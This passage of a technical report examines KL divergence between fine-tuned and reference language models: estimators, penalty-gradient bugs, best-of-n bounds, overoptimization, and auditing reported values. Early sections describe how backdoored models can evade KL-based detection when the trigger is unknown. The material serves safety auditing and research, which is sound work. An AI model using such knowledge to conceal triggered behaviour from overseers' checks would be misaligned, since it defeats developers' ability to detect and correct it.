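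Published KL measurements on backdoored models tend to compare one model's outputs on different prompts. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) studies classifiers built on backdoored language models and, in a handful of cases, reports a KL of 0.09 to 3.8 between predictions on clean and triggered text. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tried to detect a backdoor by comparing the first token of a model's responses to different sets of prompts. The model usually began its answers to harmful requests with "Sorry", but when the trigger was present it often began with "Sure", as it did for harmless requests. The KL between harmless and triggered harmful prompts was therefore small, and the test did not reliably reveal the backdoor.

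Comparing the policy with a clean reference model on the same triggered requests should reveal the change from "Sorry" to "Sure". But the developer would have to know the trigger or include it in the prompts by chance.

### RL's Razor

The best evidence that KL on the training task is informative about other prompts comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using different settings. Some versions learned from example answers and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

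The forward KL on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting, with a quadratic fit explaining 71 percent of the variance (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites for the finding comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier.

The toy experiment is still informative because it let Shenfeld and colleagues manipulate the KL directly. They first trained a network on two tasks together, telling even handwritten digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing, and then trained it further on the digit task alone. Naming any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different output distributions solved the task perfectly. They calculated which of these distributions was closest to the original network's and trained on labels drawn from it. This network forgot less about clothing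 than one trained by reinforcement learning. Weight change explained at most 58 percent of the variance in forgetting, while the policy-first KL explained 93 percent, nearly as much as the forward KL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They estimated the forward KL from 100 examples for each trained model, compared it with the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets, and found a correlation of 0.52. For a given model and task, reinforcement learning always gave the smallest KL and the smallest loss of accuracy, in line with *RL's Razor*. Across tasks, however, the size of the KL could be a misleading guide to how much accuracy was lost.

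| Model and training | Forward KL on the task | Average loss on other tasks (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 (a slight gain) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuning on its own correct answers to knowledge questions | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuning on its own correct answers to knowledge questions | 39.3 | 34.6 |

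A developer comparing several training runs on one task can reasonably expect the run with the smallest KL to forget least. But the table is not evidence that a KL of 3 nats is safe on other prompts, or that 70 nats is dangerous.

Both studies measured forgetting, which is a loss of old abilities, but a budget argument concerns new or more frequent behaviours, which neither study measured. Forward KL suits the study of forgetting because it averages over the reference model's outputs, but it can't serve as K. Both studies also compare average accuracies, which reveal little about a rare kind of prompt. The "Quartz ledger" model could fit the *RL's Razor* curve perfectly, with almost no KL on ordinary prompts and almost no forgetting, even if its behaviour on triggered prompts had changed completely.

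Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism by which KL on one task would disrupt performance on others, and that the relationship is untested in frontier models. They measured KL on the new task's prompts partly because the set of earlier tasks is too large to measure. A developer worried about a particular kind of request can measure the KL on those requests directly.

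### Measuring and reporting by prompt

1. Name the prompt set, and give its source and the share of each kind of prompt. Reporting the KL separately for each kind lets readers recalculate the average for a different mix. In the mixture example, a reader who expects the rare prompts to make up 5 percent of deployment gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.95 nats.

2. Report quantiles of the per-prompt KL alongside the mean: the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the largest value. In the example, the median is 1 nat and the largest value is 200, so a reader would spot the problem at once. If 300 randomly drawn prompts all have a KL below some level, at most 1 percent of prompts in that distribution exceed it, with 95 percent confidence. Bringing the 1 percent down to 0.1 takes about 3,000 prompts.

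3. Sample enough responses per prompt for the quantiles to mean something. One response per prompt is often the most efficient choice for estimating the mean, but it makes prompts look more different than they are. If every prompt had a KL of 2 nats and the log-ratios were normally distributed, the 99th percentile of single log-ratios would be 6.7 nats. With 25 responses per prompt, the 99th percentile of the prompt averages would be 2.9. Estimator noise also varies between prompts, so each extreme value deserves a second sample before anyone relies on it.

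4. Measure on held-out prompts from the training distribution as well as on the training prompts. A large gap between the two suggests that the policy has learned particular prompts, and a figure from the training set would then misstate the divergence even on new prompts of the same kind.

5. Add prompts that resemble deployment, with the system prompts that the product uses. If the policy will also run without an instruction that it had in training, as in Latif and colleagues' tests, measure both versions. Harmful requests need their own figure, because an average over mostly harmless traffic would bury them.

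6. Include conversations of several turns, and let the policy write all the assistant's replies. The user's messages cancel in the log-ratio, as tool outputs do, provided that the user would respond to the same text in the same way. The KL of the whole conversation is then the sum over the policy's replies. Ten replies at 1 nat each come to 10 nats, which raises the limit on a one-in-a-million behaviour from 9.5 percent for a single reply to 76 percent for the conversation. If the earlier replies come from saved transcripts, the KL of the next reply is correct for that particular context, but adding up such values does not give the KL of a conversation with the policy.

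## Checking whether the KL penalty limits the divergence

The coefficient β of a KL penalty doesn't show how far the policy moved from its reference model. Training reports often mention the penalty as a sign that the policy stayed close, and it may have had that effect, but one common coding mistake leaves the penalty with no average effect on the policy, whatever the value of β.

### Why β does not fix the KL

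The formula for the optimal policy, used in earlier examples, follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Fix a prompt and maximise the average reward minus β times the KL, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of response y to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

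where c is the multiplier for the constraint. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward and β appear only as a ratio, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore defines its penalty strength as the coefficient divided by the reward scale. A reader who knows β but not the size of the rewards can't tell whether the penalty is strong or weak.

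The optimal policy's KL from the reference model also depends on the reference model's pass rate. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing responses. Its KL is therefore the binary KL between its own pass rate and the reference model's.

| β | KL if the reference model passes 50% of the time | KL if it passes 10% | KL if it passes 0.1% |
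| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

The policy barely diverges from the reference model on the hardest prompts at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it diverges more on them than on any others. The same coefficient can therefore produce very different divergences on different prompts in one training run.

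GRPO complicates this further because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a tenth of the responses pass, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the difference between passing and failing becomes 3.3 instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the pass rate after repeated rounds of this training, assuming the reference model stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum. With β = 0.5 and a starting pass rate of 10 percent, the formula gives 99 percent after one round and practically 100 percent after two. The KL ends at 2.30 nats, compared with 0.41 without the rescaling.

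The reward scale is sometimes unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on a reward derived from how reinforcement learning changed a teacher. The size of that reward depends on the teacher's β, which can't be determined from the two teacher checkpoints, so no single coefficient suits every teacher and student.

Developers may also choose β for reasons unrelated to a KL budget. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared human ratings at different values of β and found that they were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). These ratings are a good reason to pick 0.01, but they don't show how far the resulting model diverges from the reference model.

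### The least KL for certain success

In the 10 percent column, the KL stops at 2.30 nats, which is ln 10. A policy that always passes must put all its probability on responses that had a total probability of 10 percent under the reference model. The closest such policy multiplies each of their probabilities by 10, so every response it generates has a log-ratio of ln 10. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that no other policy that always passes has a KL this low, and that the optimal policy approaches this one as β goes to zero.

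So 2.3 nats is the least KL that gives a 100% pass rate, however small the coefficient. A real policy can have a much larger KL. For example, a model that always gives the same correct answer passes every time, but if the reference model writes that answer with probability e^(−50), the KL is 50 nats. At β = 0.001, the extra 47.7 nats reduce the objective by only 0.048, so a pass rate 5 percentage points higher would more than make up for them.

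Dymetman argues that a small β encourages this kind of narrowing in practice, because a neural network can't represent the ideal policy exactly. In one of his examples, the reference model passes half the time. One candidate policy passes 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their original proportions, with a KL of 0.44 nats from the reference model. Another passes 98 percent of the time but gives a single answer in 88 percent of its responses, and its KL is 1.22 nats. When β is below about 0.064, the narrower policy scores higher on the penalised objective despite its larger KL.

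The coefficient does supply an upper limit if training has not lowered the penalised objective. The reference model starts with a KL of zero, so in that case

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{gain in average reward}}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.001 and a reward gain of 0.6, the limit is 600 nats, which is far too high to support a budget argument for any of this report's examples of rare behaviours. The limit also assumes that the objective did not fall, and confirming that would require measuring the KL.

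Training rarely reaches the optimum. In the sentiment experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, policies trained on two million continuations still received clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs that differed only in random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL values at the same β.

### Why a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

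An optimiser changes a model's weights using a gradient, the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. To lower the KL, it needs the gradient of the KL. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a correct estimate of the KL usually doesn't give this gradient.

The reason is that changing the weights has two effects on an average over the policy's responses. It changes the estimate computed for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. For any estimator k,

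$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,k\,\nabla \ln\pi(y)\,\right] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,\nabla k\,\right]$$

Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the reward, the program treats it as a fixed score, so the update uses only the first term on the right. In the loss, the program differentiates the formula, so the update uses only the second term. Shah and colleagues note that doing both recovers the full gradient, up to a scaling factor.

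For k1, the log-ratio ℓ, the second term is zero. The reference model doesn't change during training, so ∇ℓ equals ∇ ln π(y), and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\ln\pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The first term is therefore the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward is correct. If k1 is in the loss instead, it adds only noise that averages to zero, and raising β increases that noise without penalising divergence.

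For k3, which adds w − 1 to ℓ, the gradient in the loss is ∇ℓ − w∇ ln π(y). The average of ∇ℓ is zero, and since w is π_ref divided by π, the rest becomes

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".) In the reward, k3 gives the gradient of the KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. It is therefore biased in both places, even though its average value is correct.

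The biased coins used earlier show the difference. The reference model is a fair coin, and training adjusts the policy's log-odds of heads. A positive number means the penalty lowers the log-odds, which moves the policy back towards the fair coin.

| Penalty | Average gradient, 55/45 policy | Average gradient, 90/10 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact KL | 0.0497 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.0497 | 0.198 |
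| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.0497 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.0003 | −0.202 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.0500 | 0.400 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes this policy further from its reference model. With k3 in the loss, the penalty pushes in the right direction, but its gradient is twice as large as it should be for the 90/10 coin. Although k2's value is biased, its gradient in the loss is correct, because differentiating half of ℓ² gives ℓ∇ ln π(y), the same expression as for k1 in the reward.

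### Divergence that comes later in the response

Many programs compute a KL loss for each token and add up the gradients. Tang and Munos show that this omits part of the gradient even if every token's own KL gradient is exact, because an early token affects which later positions the policy reaches.

Suppose the fine-tuned model and the reference model both begin with token A half the time and token B half the time. After A, the rest of the response adds 10 nats of KL, and after B it adds none, so the whole-response KL is 5 nats. Lowering the fine-tuned model's probability of A from 50 to 40 percent would add 0.02 nats at the first token and remove 1 nat from the rest of the response. A token-by-token loss gives no gradient towards this change, because the two models already agree at the first token.

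The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇ ln π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\right)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient can leave out earlier log-ratios because a token doesn't affect what came before it, so those terms average to zero. Putting k1 in the reward gives this gradient, as long as the training algorithm credits each token with the penalties that follow it.

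### Training runs with each placement

Shah and colleagues first checked the theory on a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability of a one depends on how many ones came before. They estimated the gradients 200 times, using 1,000 sequences each time. The bias was low with k1 in the reward and largest with k3 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, the gradients had relatively low variance but high bias.

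They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The policy being trained generated five responses per problem.

| Placement | What the average gradient lowers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Whole-response KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Llama unstable except at β = 0.1; Qwen stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1 |
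| k3 in the reward | KL minus a token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β, in both models |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

The stable Qwen runs with k1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the unstable runs. A report of such a run could truthfully give a β of 1, a thousand times the coefficient used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though nothing held the policy near its reference model.

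Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain in accuracy was 6.2 percent on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.1 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's relative gains were 15.9 percent in mathematics and 3.7 percent on the science questions. In both models, a larger β lowered accuracy.

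In a further test at β = 0.1, Qwen did better with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss than with k3 in the loss alone. This supports the explanation that the gradient was responsible, because k3 performed well once the missing term was restored.

When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a KL penalty did best. But when the model generating samples was several versions behind the one being trained, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised otherwise unstable runs. A developer may therefore have good reason to use a KL penalty even if it does little to limit the final divergence.

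These experiments are strong evidence about stability and accuracy for models of this size. They give less evidence about KL budgets, because Shah and colleagues plotted the forward KL.

### What k3 in the loss penalises

GRPO made it common to put k3 in the loss, so k3's effect on rare behaviours matters. At each position in a response written by the policy, k3's average gradient lowers the forward KL between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. The forward KL is zero only when the two distributions match, so the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model. This may explain why training was stable, and it is consistent with the lower forward KL that Shah and colleagues measured with k3 in the loss.

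The forward KL averages over the reference model's distribution, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives common tokens almost no probability, but hardly penalises one that makes rare tokens common. Suppose a single token determines whether a response shows some behaviour, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares the policies that maximise the reward under the two penalties at β = 0.1.

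| Probability under the reference model | Optimum with the intended KL penalty | Optimum with the forward-KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 90% |
| One in a hundred | 99.6% | 90% |

For the one-in-a-million behaviour, the KL at the optimum is 0.19 nats with the intended penalty and 12.1 nats with the forward-KL penalty. The last column follows from Tang and Munos's formula for the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty, βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. When the rewarded behaviour is very rare, λ is almost exactly 1, so the other responses have a total probability of about β and the rewarded behaviour has a probability of about 1 − β.

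Training might never discover the behaviour, since it happens only once in a million responses. But if training does find it, k3 in the loss gives far less protection against a rare exploit of the reward than one would expect from the printed objective.

Putting k3 in the loss has nearly the same effect as using the correct token-level gradient when the policy stays close to its reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, the two methods gave about the same reward at each KL. With k1 in the loss, the model reached the same reward only at a larger KL, whatever the coefficient. The first two methods gave different results when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made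 little progress. Gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced the KL even faster.

### Coefficients that aim at a target

The controller that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used to reach a target KL was a response to the differences between random seeds. At each update it computes the relative error and changes β in proportion:

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right) \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,\delta_t)$$

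If the KL is above the target, the controller raises β by at most 2 percent per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for vivid descriptions, with continuations of 24 tokens. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the controller with steps up to twice as large.

Some developers still use this approach. *Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, sets a target token-level KL of 0.15, with an intended range of 0.10 to 0.20. Its controller also responds to accumulated past error and to how quickly the error is changing, which helps it settle sooner and overshoot less. Several of the reasoning-model reports compared earlier, including *DeepSeek-R1*, give a fixed coefficient instead.

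A method described as "adaptive KL control" may not have a KL target. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* adjusts its KL coefficient during training according to the sign of the average reward, to keep the reward and the penalty in balance.

Even a KL target does not cap the KL, because the controller reacts only after the KL has risen, and the target applies to the average over the current training prompts, so individual prompts can exceed it. If *Pixelis*'s target is in nats, it also allows a total of 30 nats over a 200-token response.

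A controller also can't fix a penalty that has the wrong gradient. With k1 in the loss, a KL above the target would make β rise by up to 2 percent per update. At the maximum rate, β would be about 1,000 times larger after 350 updates, but the increase would only add noise.

### Measuring the KL separately

Researchers can check whether the penalty limits the divergence by measuring the KL with code that doesn't depend on the penalty term. They can save checkpoints during training and use fresh responses to estimate each one's whole-response KL from the starting model. They can then repeat the run with β set to zero and with at least two positive values, using several random seeds for each. If the KL at a given level of reward doesn't fall as β rises, the penalty isn't limiting the divergence.

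A shorter test is to take a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference model and continue training it with the penalty on and every reward set to zero. If the penalty limits the divergence, the measured KL should fall towards zero. When Tang and Munos ran a version of this test on a policy with 100 possible responses, the KL drifted upwards with k1 in the loss and fell with the correct gradient.

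k3 in the loss can pass the shorter test because the forward KL also reaches zero when the models match. The 90/10 coin separates them. Pass the coin's two probabilities through the training code, average the penalty's gradient over many flips, and divide by β. A result near 0.2 is correct, while 0.4 indicates the forward KL and zero indicates k1 in the loss.

Outsiders usually can't run these tests, but they can ask where the developer placed the penalty and which estimator it used.

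## Putting a reported value into a budget argument

A line in a training report, such as "KL 0.01", can have several of the faults described so far. Some published values avoid most of them because they are calculated from a formula, without sampling log-ratios.

### Best-of-n values come from a formula

Many papers give the KL of best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-reward response of n drawn from the reference model, as exactly

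$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking responses by reward. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a random response from the reference model, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Over the selected responses, ln u averages −1/n, so the log-ratio averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

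This derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. If the reference model often repeats itself, selecting the best draw changes the distribution less than the ranks alone would imply, so the formula is only an upper bound. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference model is a fair coin and heads has the higher reward, so best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips are tails.

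| n | Formula (nats) | True KL for the coin (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The true KL never exceeds ln 2, because selection can at most double the probability of heads, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. A pass/fail reward also caps the true KL. If 10 percent of responses pass and the developer breaks ties at random, the true KL stays below ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, for every n.

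The formula is nearly exact when the n sampled responses are unlikely to include repeats. If no response has a probability above δ under the reference model, the formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ too high. With δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats for n = 16 but 2 nats for n = 1,000. Long, open-ended answers usually meet the condition, but short factual answers may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was loose at n of about 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

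An overstated K is safe in a budget argument because it only raises the limit on the behaviour's probability. Best-of-n sampling also has a much tighter limit that doesn't use KL. The selected response can show a behaviour only if at least one of the n draws does, so the behaviour's probability p in the selected response is at most 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e is its probability in a single draw. The table compares the two limits for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

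| n | Formula (nats) | Limit on p from the KL | Limit on p from counting draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17% | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 76% | 5.8% |

The limits differ so much because best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n. A trained policy with the same KL may multiply the probability of a few rare responses by a far larger factor. Neither the formula nor the counting limit applies once a developer fine-tunes a model on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2.

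A developer who wants a closer value for best-of-n itself can use ε, the reference model's probability for the selected response. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of

$$\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

over selected responses is also an upper bound on the KL. For the coin at n = 16 it gives 0.69 nats, which is almost exact. For very unlikely responses it gives ln 16 = 2.77, so there the original formula is better. Each term lies between 0 and ln n, so unlike an ordinary log-ratio it cannot hide an enormous value in an unsampled response. They also propose a third expression that follows the true KL closely in their examples. They conjecture that its average is always an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random tests agree, but they have no proof.

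In a related procedure, a developer keeps sampling until a response reaches a reward threshold. The KL is then ln(1/w), where w is the chance that a single response from the reference model reaches the threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of attempts, is an unbiased estimate of this KL and requires no log-probabilities.

Soft best-of-n picks one of N candidates at random, with weights that grow exponentially with reward. An earlier bound on its KL uses only N and the range of the rewards. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the KL is at most that of the optimal KL-penalised policy with the same β. With a pass/fail reward, a 10 percent pass rate, β = 0.2 and 1,000 candidates, the earlier bound is 4.86 nats and the new one is 1.96. The paper also gives an estimator whose average is at least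 the true KL and at most ln 2 above the optimal policy's KL.

### KL as a common scale for training methods

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the best-of-n formula to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale. They studied how far a developer can optimise an imperfect reward before quality falls. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies with either method and scored the results with the gold model.

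The gold score first rose and then fell as the KL grew. With d for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

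Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more to lower it. Best-of-n's KL grows with the logarithm of n, while the KL of unpenalised reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL in the Gaussian example also grows with the square of the number of steps when the policy moves steadily in one direction. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

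Since the formula is an upper bound, the true gap in KL between the methods could be wider. The difference between the bound and the true KL is probably negligible for long answers, but some of the prompts had short ones, such as a riddle for which the response selected at n = 10 in a printed sample was "A sponge".

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty is no reason to trust a policy more than an unpenalised one at the same KL.

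Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A change unrelated to the reward can add KL without altering the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Suppose a response has 100 places where the reference model is equally likely to write "do not" or "don't", and the policy always writes "don't". This adds 69 nats of KL, but few readers would notice. By comparison, the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured in Llama 2 requires only 3.3 nats.

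In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. In the runs that moved furthest from the reference model, quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined as the KL kept rising.

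Rafailov and colleagues describe the seven coefficients as KL budgets, but the same coefficient led to different divergences. IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the other two methods, and the smallest model ended with a much higher KL than the larger ones. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about as well as Gao's curve, so the data support the rise and fall more than any particular formula.

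They also fitted each response's log-ratio to its length. The fit was closer at small KL values, so the early divergence of these policies came largely from a preference for longer answers. A small KL may therefore reflect a consistent change in one crude feature rather than slight changes in many.

### What later studies measured

Results since 2024 have not produced a safe KL level that carries over between set-ups. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards varied output instead of penalising divergence from the reference model. For Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL rose steadily without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at similar KL values. Gao and colleagues had found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the effect of model size also varies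 between set-ups.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much KL is worth spending when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, a policy with a KL of K can raise the average true reward by at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

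The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K). A second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a share p of these are relevant to a given prompt. Optimisation can't reliably select among responses about which the data contain no information. Together the limits are

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once the budget K passes ln(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise the limit. For M = 300,000 comparisons, this threshold is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 8.7 nats if 1 percent are.

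Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gain followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992) far better than M itself (0.571). The gain followed ln M almost as well (0.990), so this test doesn't confirm the exact form.

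The experiment used the formula as the KL scale for best-of-n, and tested the optimal KL-penalised policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. With a sample of that size, neither can reach a KL above about 9 nats. The paper leaves trained policies to future work, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trained policy at 20 nats. The bound also concerns average reward, so a policy could satisfy it while a rare and harmful behaviour became common.

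*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares best-of-n with the policy that has the highest reward within a KL budget, for a simplified language model and a reward that adds up along the response. The budget is δ nats per token, or mδ for m tokens, and n is e^(mδ). As responses grow longer, the KL per token between the two policies goes to zero. This result might seem to justify comparing methods by KL.

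This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared best-of-n with policies that reinforcement learning produced in practice. The theorem's ideal policy may be far from those policies. Even if the per-token difference shrinks to zero, the difference over whole responses can grow. The required n also soon becomes impractical. At 0.01 nats per token and 2,000 tokens, it is e^20, or about 485 million draws per answer.

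KL has sometimes been a good way to compare how much methods forget, as in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier. In a further test, a network trained by reinforcement learning and a second network fine-tuned on its outputs had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

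*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting for several ways of teaching new facts to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On one dataset, methods with a larger per-token KL caused more forgetting. On another, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was computed from only six trained models, so the study is weak evidence against the relationship, but it is a reason not to rank methods by KL alone.

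Chen and colleagues offer a possible reason why such rankings change. In their simulations with bell curves, fine-tuning on examples could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when the starting distribution had several peaks, a case they consider closer to a language model.

### Auditing "KL 0.01"

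Suppose a developer reports "KL 0.01" after reinforcement learning and concludes that a one-in-a-million behaviour must still be rare. According to the appendix, the value is k3 pooled over all tokens in the last training batch, and responses averaged 2,000 tokens. The batch contained 64 training prompts with 8 responses each.

If the printed value of 0.01 nats were the whole-response KL, the binary-KL inequality would limit the behaviour to about 0.16 percent of responses, and the developer's conclusion would be reasonable.

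The reported 0.01 nats is a pooled mean per token, so the KL for a whole response of 2,000 tokens is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 nats. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this conversion for responses of a fixed length and combines it with Pinsker's inequality to bound how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task. At 20 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.2 on the change in any probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

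The binary-KL inequality also sets no limit on this behaviour. Under the split of the KL that *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves again, raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to certainty takes 13.8 of the 20 nats, and the other 6.2 can go to differences among the responses that show it. Even a one-in-a-billion behaviour could reach a probability of 97 percent within the same 20 nats.

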